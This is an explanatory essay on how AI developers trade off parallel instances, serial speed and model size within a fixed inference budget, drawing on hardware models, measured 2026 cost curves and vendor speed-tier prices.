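# How to divide inference compute among more AI instances, faster instances and larger models

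## What can a fixed inference budget buy?

Inference is the running of a trained AI model, as distinct from its training. AI developers sell inference to customers and also use it in their own research, where language models working as agents (carrying out whole tasks with the help of tools) write code, run experiments and look for bugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of the company's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In total, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

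A fixed inference budget can buy many copies of a model working in parallel, fewer copies that each write faster, or a larger model that does better work but costs more to run. All three use the same chips and money, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. OpenAI offers its customers similar choices. Its GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes, priced at $30, $15 and $6 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Customers can also ask for faster service, and an "ultra" setting puts four agents on one task in parallel.

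### Tokens, instances and weights

A language model can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time, as the computing magazine ACM Queue explains. *Framing LLM Inference* describes how the chips read the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, compute how likely each possible next token is, pick one, add it to the text and start again. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a developer cannot split a single chain of reasoning into pieces and generate them on separate machines at the same time.

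An instance, or copy, is one such running text with its own context, like a single conversation or a single agent's work on a task. The number of instances working at once is n, and the serial speed s is the number of tokens per second that each generates. The weights stay the same while the model runs, so many instances can share one set. The chips can read the weights once to compute the next token for many instances together, and the number of instances they handle together is the batch size.

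Instances cannot share their histories in the same way. For each instance, the chips store intermediate results about all the earlier tokens, which the model's attention mechanism uses to produce each new token. This store is called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), and it grows with the text. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model with ten trillion parameters. All instances share one set of weights, which takes up 5 terabytes. Another 11 terabytes hold the caches of 440 instances with an average of 20,000 tokens of text each, or 25 gigabytes per instance.

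A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights, written N. N is a rough guide to how capable the model is and what it costs to run. Some models use every parameter for every token, but mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Their active parameters, the ones used for a given token, are therefore far fewer than the total the chips must store. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in autumn 2025, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

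### The budget identity

Copies, speed and cost are tied together by simple accounting. If c is the cost of one token and B is the budget per second, then

n × s × c = B

Multiplying the first two factors gives the total number of tokens per second, and the third converts tokens into money. This doesn't depend on how research works, so it holds for any developer who spends the whole budget.

Model size affects c, since a token from a larger model generally costs more, so it does not need a separate factor. Speed appears as s but also raises c, because serving the same model faster usually means sharing each reading of the weights among fewer instances. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the lowest cost per token at each speed for several well-known models.

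Suppose the budget is $3,600 an hour and a model generates 50 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens. One copy then costs $1.80 an hour, so the budget pays for 2,000 copies running at once.

| Choice | Tokens per second, each copy | Cost per million tokens | Copies | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | $10 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Twice the speed, same cost per token | 100 | $10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
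| Twice the speed, twice the cost per token | 100 | $20 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Larger model, five times the cost per token | 50 | $50 | 400 | 20,000 |

If the cost per token didn't depend on speed, doubling the speed of each copy would halve the number of copies and leave total output unchanged. When faster tokens cost more, total output falls too. In the example, the developer can run only a fifth as many copies of the larger model. A factor of five is plausible because OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model has five times the output price of its smallest.

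Dean's forecast includes a more extreme trade of copies for speed. A thousand of the imagined chips could run 440,000 copies of the ten-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second. Or the developer could spread each set of weights over ten chips, cut the batch size to ten, and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but with 440 times fewer copies, total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Each token would therefore take about fifteen times as much chip time. Dean optimistically assumes that traffic between the ten chips causes no delay, and the chip itself is a guess. Still, a penalty this large suggests that a developer should choose very high speed only if it is worth a great deal.

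### Why research labor is more than a count of tokens

Tokens are an input to the research the developer wants. Effective research labor is the contribution of an AI workforce, measured in a common unit such as human researchers, after accounting for the number of instances, their speed and their capability.

The simplest way to estimate how many workers an inference budget can buy is to divide the tokens a model produces each day by the tokens needed to match one human workday. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute goes through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On software tasks with known human completion times, however, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a human workday. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from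 400,000 to about 300 million. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate for a future system with expert-level research skills and running costs like today's. They divided ten trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day and got 20 million researchers, to within a factor of ten.

These are reasonable ways to get a sense of scale, but they are of little use for dividing a budget because they depend only on the product n × s. A thousand copies at 50 tokens per second count as the same workforce as five hundred copies at 100. Epoch AI acknowledges that it glossed over how fast the systems run, and also points out that current AI systems cannot do many tasks that people can, however much inference they use.

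When each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before, only faster generation or a model that needs fewer tokens will finish the chain of reasoning sooner. Suppose a problem has a hundred such steps and each takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, each step takes a minute and the whole problem takes an hour and forty minutes. A hundred copies of the model could not solve it in one minute, but in the same hour and forty minutes they could solve a hundred such problems or try a hundred approaches to this one, and either might be valuable.

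Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, illustrates such constraints with a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell objects that the usual growth models leave out this constraint. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are.

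Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI instances can start from identical contexts and share code and experiment logs without the years of training that a new human colleague needs. So it is hard to tell from human experience alone how quickly the benefit of adding copies shrinks.

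In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the number of effective AI researchers as K × C^γ, where K is the quantity of inference compute, C is the capability of the model and γ is how much capability counts relative to quantity. They put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One extra point on the index would then add as many effective researchers as a 16 to 35 percent increase in inference compute. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

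Such a formula implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute, and assigns the remaining tasks to people.

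In that model, extra copies can increase research only up to a limit. With Tadepalli's own value for how well one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half of all research tasks raises total research to at most about six times what the human staff would manage alone, even with unlimited compute. If the AI can do 90 percent of tasks, the limit is around 370 times. The exact figures depend heavily on that one value. But to the extent that research needs all of its parts, it seems right that more copies only bring a developer closer to the limit, and that raising the limit takes a more capable model.

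A larger model seems to help much more on some tasks than on others. On KernelGen, one of OpenAI's tests of AI research skills, the largest GPT-5.6 model scored 61.1 percent and the smallest 22.4 percent. But on the company's combined index of such tests, the middle model came within two points of the largest at half the price per token. Neither comparison shows whether several attempts by a cheaper model would have matched one attempt by a more expensive one.

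### Experiments need compute of their own

An AI system that does research on training models usually has to test its ideas, which also takes chips. Inference compute runs the AI researchers, and experiment compute is used for the test training runs and other trials they design. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the two separately among a developer's uses of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues treat them as separate inputs to research.

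Little is known about how developers split their chips between inference and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. OpenAI has reported that internal coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of its research compute in the six months to July 2026, but did not give the share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. Dean put experiments at 4 percent of the company's compute that year. The gap is wide even allowing for differences in what the estimates measure. Dean's figure is a share of all compute, including what serves customers, and the two estimates presumably also draw the line between an experiment and a training run in different places.

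For late 2027, Dean expected a leading company to use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 6 percent for running AI researchers, because a larger share for the researchers would leave too few chips to test their ideas. A developer can therefore change the size of its inference budget, which might help more than dividing it differently. This section treats the budget as fixed, but experiment compute still affects how much research the budget produces. An agent that spends most of the day waiting for a training run gains little from generating text faster, and a thousand extra agents may only lengthen the queue for experiments.

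A developer with a fixed budget can get more copies, more speed or a larger model only by giving up some of the others, and the identity gives the amount. In the invented example, doubling the speed means running only a quarter as many copies. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much research the lost copies would have done and how much sooner the remaining ones get their results. If moving a dollar from copies to speed, or to a larger model, would produce more research, the developer is running too many copies.

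## Why does a faster instance cost more per token?

The budget identity doesn't determine how much the cost of a token, c, rises when a developer makes each instance faster. The speed-cost frontier shows the lowest attainable cost per token at each serial speed, for a particular model and chip. Erdil derives it from three properties of the hardware: how fast a chip does arithmetic, how fast it reads its memory, and how long several chips take to exchange results. The examples mostly use Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newer chips are faster, but the same three properties limit their speed.

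### One chip

Each step takes one reading of the weights for the whole batch and about two operations per weight for each instance. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two:

time per token = max( pN / M , 2Nb / F )

Here p is the number of bytes that store each of the N parameters, b the batch size, M the bytes the chip can read per second and F the operations it can do per second. Reading takes as long for one instance as for a hundred, whereas the arithmetic grows with the batch. The two take equal time at the critical batch size,

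b* = pF / 2M

The critical batch size doesn't depend on model size. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second and reads about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so at 16-bit precision (two bytes per parameter) its critical batch size is about 300.

Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes. Reading them takes 4.8 milliseconds, so no instance can run faster than about 206 tokens per second. If the chip serves a single instance, the arithmetic takes only 16 microseconds of each step, and tokens cost $2.70 per million. With 300 instances each one still gets 206 tokens per second, but the cost falls to just under one cent per million. With 600, every instance runs at half the speed and the cost stays where it was. (The formulas are Erdil's and the worked figures follow from them.)

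In this simple picture, a single chip has no trade-off between speed and cost per token. The critical batch size gives both the highest speed and the lowest cost, so a developer with enough work to fill the batch has no reason to choose another size.

Real chips fall well short of the limit when they serve one instance. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that Llama 3.1 8B ran on an H100 at roughly 60 tokens per second, about 30 percent of the speed that memory reading alone would allow. On the L4, a chip with less than a tenth of the H100's memory speed, the model reached 78 percent of that chip's limit. A chip runs a model as a long series of small programs, and starting each one takes time that does not shrink as the memory gets faster. When Chen had the H100 replay the whole series from one command, a similar model ran 26 percent faster, compared with 3 percent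 on the L4. These startup times explain part of the H100's shortfall, but clearly not all of it.

The formula also leaves out the KV caches, which instances cannot share. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and caches about 360 kilobytes per token. For an instance with 100,000 tokens of history, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache to generate each new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so in a batch of more than about seven such instances, the chips read more cache than weights. Reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and a larger batch does not reduce that. DeepSeek-V3, whose attention mechanism compresses the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, should be around six times cheaper to run at low speed with this much history.

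Research agents are likely to have long histories. The median request in a coding-agent benchmark has 140,000 tokens of input, according to *InferenceX Articles* (2026), a collection from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. With histories that long, each added instance slows the others, so the developer has to choose between more instances and faster ones even on a single chip.

### Many chips

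A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, too much for an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Even if the model fit, the chip would need 42 milliseconds to read it, which would limit each instance to 24 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the limit for such a model at a few tens of tokens per second even on the single chip with the fastest conventional memory.

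To make an instance faster, the developer splits the weights across several chips, which read their shares at the same time, so eight chips finish in an eighth of the time. But each chip has only part of each result, so after every matrix multiplication the chips have to exchange their parts and add them up before they can start the next one. A standard model needs four exchanges per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 for every token.

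If a message takes about one microsecond to pass between two chips, and the number of chips in each exchange grows with the square root of the total k, Erdil's equation for the time per token at or below the critical batch size is

time per token = 2Lrt(√k − 1) + pN / kM

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time for one message. Adding chips makes the second term smaller and the first term larger. The table applies the equation to Llama 3 70B, with a batch size of 303 throughout.

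| Chips per copy of the weights | Reading, ms per token | Communication, ms per token | Tokens per second, each instance | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 | $0.09 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 | $1.13 |

Going from four chips to eight raises an instance's speed by almost three quarters but its cost per token by less than a fifth. The model runs fastest on 26 chips, so even a developer who did not care about money would stop there. On a hundred chips, each instance would run more slowly and cost more than five times as much per token as on 26.

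Setting the derivative to zero gives the fastest setting for any model. When the best number of chips is large, the shortest possible time per token is approximately

3 × (Lrt)^(2/3) × (pN/M)^(1/3)

The exponents show that the delay in each exchange limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Halving the delay shortens the minimum time by 37 percent, while doubling the bandwidth shortens it by only about 20 percent. Jacob Steinhardt observed in 2022 that without such delays, a developer could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token, by using eight times as many chips.

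Larger models have lower maximum speeds. The equation gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, 148 for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and 86 for Google's PaLM (540 billion). If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of model size, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of model size. A model four times as large could then run at most half as fast, and would cost at least four times as much per token because of the extra arithmetic.

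This square-root rule fits the available measurements fairly well. Google's engineers reached 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the 4 milliseconds for the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. Given 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, it predicts 135 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for the 405-billion one, about what the leading providers on Nvidia chips achieved in 2024. Erdil warns against relying too heavily on this agreement, because the derivation ignores several effects that ought to slow large models further but seem to cancel out in practice. The rule is also limited to models that use all their parameters for every token, which many of the largest no longer do.

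### Why the real curve is steeper

In the table, a token at the fastest speed costs only 2.6 times as much as the arithmetic alone would. The simple equation generally gives an increase of about this size. At the fastest setting, the chips spend about twice as long communicating as reading, so they work for only a third of the time and each token takes about three times the minimum chip time. If the simple equation included every cost, developers would have little reason to run anything slowly.

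But the equation ignores the limit on how fast the links between chips can carry data. The chips have to exchange partial results for every instance in the batch, so the traffic grows with the batch. For a batch of 100 instances and a fairly large model, Erdil calculates that sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange within an eight-chip server, on top of the roughly 7 microseconds that even a tiny exchange takes. With 320 exchanges per token, the added time comes to 5 milliseconds, more than the whole minimum in the table.

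The developer therefore has to shrink the batch below its critical size to get high speed. Each time the chips read the weights, they then serve fewer instances, and their arithmetic units are idle more of the time. Fast tokens are expensive mainly because the chips produce fewer tokens for the same hourly cost.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Developers can get around part of this with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model can do this because it processes given tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. If the large model assigns probability p to a guessed token and the small model assigned it probability q, the procedure accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution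 and discards the remaining guesses. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text written by the large model alone, so speculative decoding doesn't reduce quality.

If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses per round, a round produces on average

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

tokens. In tests with Llama models, Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9. With a rate of 0.8 and five guesses, a round gives 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a step of the large model, the round lasts as long as 1.5 such steps, and the text comes out a little over twice as fast.

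Checking the guesses takes extra arithmetic, but at small batch sizes the chips have unused capacity for it. At a fixed cost per token, Erdil's model predicts a 66 percent increase in speed for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B, with the 8-billion-parameter model making the guesses. The gain depends on where the provider operates on the speed-cost frontier. In the paper's list of economical set-ups, the 70-billion-parameter model speeds up from 69 to only 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost.

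Measured savings can be much larger. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, tested a variant called multi-token prediction, in which extra parts of the large model make the guesses. At 150 tokens per second, it cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's GB300 chips from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Doubling the speed could cut the cost by a factor of 21 if 150 tokens per second was close to the limit without the technique. The cost curve is almost vertical near that limit, so shifting it slightly towards higher speeds greatly reduces the cost at a given speed. The savings shrink at large batch sizes because there is less spare arithmetic capacity.

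Erdil's full model includes the traffic between chips, more realistic delays and speculative decoding. It gives these results for H100s:

| Model | Fastest speed, tokens per second | Chips at the fastest speed | Economical speed, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens at the economical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 |
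| GPT-4 (16-bit, reported design) | 106 | 460 | 61 | $4.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 |

The economical speeds balance cost against speed, with a heavy weight on speed. The fastest speeds leave cost out and assume that all the chips serve one instance. For Llama 3.1 405B, 48 chips then produce 122 tokens per second at about $220 per million tokens. That is 167 times the cost per token at half the speed, whereas the simple equation gives a factor of three. No one would run a model that way, and slightly lower speeds presumably cost far less.

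The maximum speed of an instance depends heavily on the delay in each exchange between chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of hardware limits by Nvidia researchers, puts the maximum for Llama 3 70B at 2,100 tokens per second, eleven times the figure in the table. The researchers modeled 128 chips with slightly faster memory than an H100's and assumed that an exchange among many chips takes 1.5 microseconds. With three exchanges in each of 80 layers, that adds 0.36 milliseconds per token. Erdil allows at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange, plus 4 microseconds to start the program before it. With four exchanges per layer, that adds 3.5 milliseconds per token.

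Davies and colleagues leave out software overheads and say delays much above a microsecond would waste the memory's speed. Both analyses therefore agree about what limits a fast instance, but disagree about how far engineers can reduce it. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the H100 figures were too pessimistic for current systems.

### Measured curves in 2026

SemiAnalysis regularly measures how many tokens per second chips produce for each user and in total, using open models and publicly available software. In one of its configurations from August 2026, raising each instance's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Each token therefore cost roughly thirty times as much when instances ran ten times faster.

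The cost per token rises unevenly along the curve. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives three points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Nvidia's B200 chips. The costs count input and output tokens together.

| Tokens per second, each instance | Instances at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 361 | $0.16 |
| 67 | 105 | $0.33 |
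| 98 | 10 | $2.04 |

Multiplying across each row gives the same number to within about 15 percent, which is consistent with the budget identity if the same chips serve all three cases. Between 37 and 67 tokens per second, each 1 percent of extra speed adds about 1.2 percent to the cost per token, but between 67 and 98 it adds almost 5 percent. Going from 37 to 67 raises speed by 80 percent and reduces the number of copies by about 70 percent. Going from 67 to 98 raises speed by less than 50 percent and reduces the remaining copies by another 90 percent. A single ratio, such as the result from Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek R1 cost seven times as much at 125 tokens per second as at 50, doesn't show that the cost rises more steeply at higher speeds.

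Cost per token can start rising steeply at a lower speed when instances have long histories. The coding-agent version of SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* uses recordings of real sessions, in which the context grows with every turn. On Nvidia's GB200 racks, going from 59 to 98 tokens per second multiplied the cost by twelve and reduced the number of instances from 192 to 6. Most of the cost increase came before 79 tokens per second. These sessions are probably closer to an AI researcher's work than the fixed-length prompts in the table, so the cost of running research agents may start rising steeply at quite a modest speed.

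The standard systems have a maximum speed that more spending cannot raise. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, none of the four chip types with results could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second on the coding-agent sessions. Several could reach that speed with fixed-length prompts, for $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens.

Better links between chips do more to lower the cost per token of slow instances than to raise the top speed. The GB200 system connects 72 chips with fast links, while ordinary B200 servers connect eight. Patel and colleagues found that when each instance ran at 60 tokens per second, a GB200 chip produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 chip. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had nearly disappeared. The batch then held so few instances that the chips had little data to send, so the delay in each exchange mattered more than the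 capacity of the links.

The most direct evidence that delay limits speed comes from TileRT, a program for running models on Nvidia chips. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second. GLM-5, a Chinese model, needs about 21 gigabytes of weights per token at 4-bit precision, so this bandwidth would allow about 3,000 tokens per second. The best result with conventional software was 256, according to SemiAnalysis. TileRT compiles the whole model into one program that stays on the chips, so they don't have to start thousands of small programs, and it lets them calculate, read and communicate at the same time. It reached 494 tokens per second, even though it ran the model at 8-bit precision, which doubles the number of bytes to read.

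That result came from eight chips serving a single instance, the only way TileRT could run at the time. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.73 per chip-hour, the output would cost about $8 per million tokens, not counting the separate chips that process the prompt. The software also needs a lot of work for each new model design, and SemiAnalysis notes that TileRT supported only a few models, one of them already a generation old.

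### Keeping the weights on the chip

The chips discussed so far store weights in separate memory stacked beside the processor. Other chips put the memory on the processor chip, where reading is much faster but each gigabyte takes up far more silicon. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of such memory, which it can read at 21,000 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 terabytes per second for an H100.

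The drawback is limited memory capacity. At the prices in Dean's forecast, $2–3 million for a Cerebras wafer and $50,000 for a B200, a dollar spent on wafers buys about fifty times as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on B200s, but only about one two-hundredth as much memory. At 4-bit precision, the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model would need nineteen wafers, not counting the memory for the instances' histories. Davies and colleagues similarly conclude from their model that designs with on-chip memory give each user higher speed, while those with conventional memory produce more tokens per dollar and per watt.

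Speed also rises less than in proportion to memory bandwidth, because the chips still have to communicate. Groq's chips, which also use on-chip memory, had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. Erdil reports that in 2024 Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on Nvidia hardware. The equation for the shortest time per token predicts a factor of 2.9, the cube root of 24.

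For several years this kind of hardware was the obvious choice for very high speeds. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Cerebras was running OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model at up to 750 tokens per second. The weights stay on the wafers, and each wafer handles a few of the model's layers, then passes the result to the next wafer.

Less than two months later, OpenAI offered a similar service on ordinary Nvidia chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a mode that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard one, on the same Blackwell generation of chips that SemiAnalysis tested. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software. Harris, who works for Nvidia, does not give the absolute speed or the number of instances per chip, so the announcement can't be used to work out what the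 speed costs to provide. It does show that a developer no longer needs special hardware to increase speed by a large amount.

SemiAnalysis points out that a company can move general-purpose chips from many slow instances to a few fast ones by changing the software, hour by hour if necessary, whereas with specialized hardware it fixes the proportions when it places the order. A developer dividing an inference budget has good reason to keep that flexibility if it is unsure how much speed is worth to its research. But on-chip memory still has an advantage at the highest speeds, because better software can bring a chip closer to the limit set by its memory but cannot raise that limit. SemiAnalysis says that Cerebras runs a standard 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-chip Nvidia server could.

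### A forecast for a research workforce

The same analysis can test Dean's forecast for 2027, in which 1,000 hypothetical chips run either 440,000 AI researchers at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 at 1,350. Both speeds are the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per step. In the slow case, each chip reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches per step at 720 terabytes per second. In the fast case, each group of ten chips reads 5.3 terabytes per step at 7,200 terabytes per second.

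Dean's curve is surprisingly flat between these extremes. In the forecast for early 2027, 300,000 copies run at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, or 17 million tokens per second per thousand chips. Each copy runs five times as fast as at the slow extreme, but total output is only about 13 percent lower. If that were right, a developer would have little reason to run its AI researchers at 45 tokens per second.

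The flatness depends on communication between chips taking no time. Dean assumes this and thinks that including communication time is unlikely to change the curves much, but Erdil's analysis gives a strong reason to doubt that. Dean's model has 250 layers, so at 1,350 tokens per second the chips have about 3 microseconds for each layer. With the delays that Erdil uses for H100s, the four exchanges in a layer would take at least 27 microseconds, and the speed would drop to about 130 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues assume only 0.2 microseconds per exchange for groups of fewer than 16 chips, which would keep the speed at about 1,100 tokens per second. The fast end of the forecast could therefore be roughly right or too high by a factor of ten, depending on how much engineers can reduce these delays.

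The slow end is also hard to achieve. Running 440 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second each takes about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Dean rates the chip as equal to a hundred H100s, or 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The chip could do this only if it ran four times as fast at 4-bit precision and was never idle.

The assumed histories of 20,000 tokens are also short. At the 140,000 tokens typical of coding agents, each cache would use seven times as much memory, and a chip could hold only about 63 copies. Total output in the slow case would drop to under 3 million tokens per second, less than three times the output in the fast case, so choosing speed would reduce output by a smaller factor. On the other hand, Dean's caches use about 1.25 megabytes per token of text, about 20 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's, and a 2027 model would probably use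 a more compact design.

Measured curves from 2026 are much steeper than the forecast. Dean's two extremes imply that 30 times the speed costs about 15 times as much per token, while SemiAnalysis found that 10 times the speed cost 30 times as much. Improvements in software like TileRT may narrow the gap, but for now a developer can expect to lose far more copies for a given gain in speed than Dean's curve implies.

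## What do buyers pay for speed, and what does the price reveal?

AI companies sell the same model at several speeds, so their prices give a second estimate of what speed costs, in addition to the measurements on open models. Buyers choose a service tier for each request. A faster tier gives answers of the same quality but costs more per token. The speed premium is the ratio of the faster tier's price to the standard price.

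### Prices by tier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a fast mode in February 2026. *Fast Mode* (2026), a note on the company's documentation, lists speeds up to 2.5 times as fast for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the standard price, or $150 per million output tokens (the ones the model writes). By November, Anthropic was charging $50 per million output tokens for fast mode on a later model, Opus 4.8, with the same advertised gain in speed. This is twice the standard price if Opus 4.8 kept the $25 rate of Opus 4.6.

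OpenAI has two faster tiers. Fast mode costs twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. Ultrafast costs six times the standard price on GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in September 2026. Harris puts Ultrafast's speed on that model at up to eight times the standard speed. On the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March 1. OpenAI's price list doesn't include a speed for Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table assumes it is also eight times the standard speed.

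The last column is the premium elasticity,

ε = ln(price multiple) / ln(speed multiple)

which is roughly the percentage rise in price per token for each 1 percent rise in speed.

| Model and tier | Date of price | Price per million output tokens | Price multiple | Speed multiple, up to | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | February 2026 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | November 2026 | $50 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
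| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | August 2026 | $40 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | September 2026 | $100 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | October 2026 | $300 | 6 | 8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | to February 28, 2027 | $120 | 3 | 8 (assumed) | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | from March 1, 2027 | $240 | 6 | 8 (assumed) | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | November 2026 | $40 | 1 | 1 | |
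| GPT-6.2 Astra, answer within 2 hours | November 2026 | $28 | 0.7 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, answer within 8 hours | November 2026 | $24 | 0.6 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | November 2026 | $20 | 0.5 | | |

An elasticity of 1 means the price per token rises in proportion to speed. By the budget identity, the number of copies a buyer can afford is inversely proportional to s^(1 + ε), where s is speed and ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.86, a buyer who doubles the speed can afford a little over a quarter as many copies. One Fast copy of GPT-6 Astra costs as much to keep running as five standard copies, and one Ultrafast copy costs as much as 48.

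These premiums are low compared with the measured cost of speed on open models. Patel and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek R1 give an elasticity of 2.1 between 50 and 125 tokens per second. Anthropic's first price was close to that, but its current price is far below it. In the SemiAnalysis configuration, a tenfold gain in speed raised the cost thirtyfold, which is an elasticity of about 1.5. OpenAI's prices are closest to Dean's forecast for 2027, with an elasticity of about 0.8.

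Current prices don't show that the forecast has already come true, because OpenAI charges the same multiples for models of very different cost. Ultrafast costs six times the standard price on both GPT-6 Astra ($300 instead of $50) and GPT-6.1 Sol ($60 instead of $10). Large models are harder to speed up than small ones, so it is very unlikely that the cost of both rose by exactly six times. The companies seem to choose round numbers that customers can remember, and costs presumably limit the choice only loosely.

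### Advertised and measured speeds

The speed multiples in the table are all maximums. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second in September 2026. Vercel, a cloud company that passes its customers' requests to AI providers, reported a median of 84 for the Fast version on live traffic. These figures make the Fast version about 1.6 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times in the table. At twice the price, the smaller speedup gives an elasticity of 1.6 instead of 0.76. Another Artificial Analysis comparison appears to put the standard speed at 45 to 47 tokens per second, which would raise the speed ratio to about 1.8 and lower the elasticity to between 1.1 and 1.2.

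Every version of the comparison gives a higher price for speed than the advertised figures do. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because one firm ran its own set of tasks and the other recorded whatever its customers sent.

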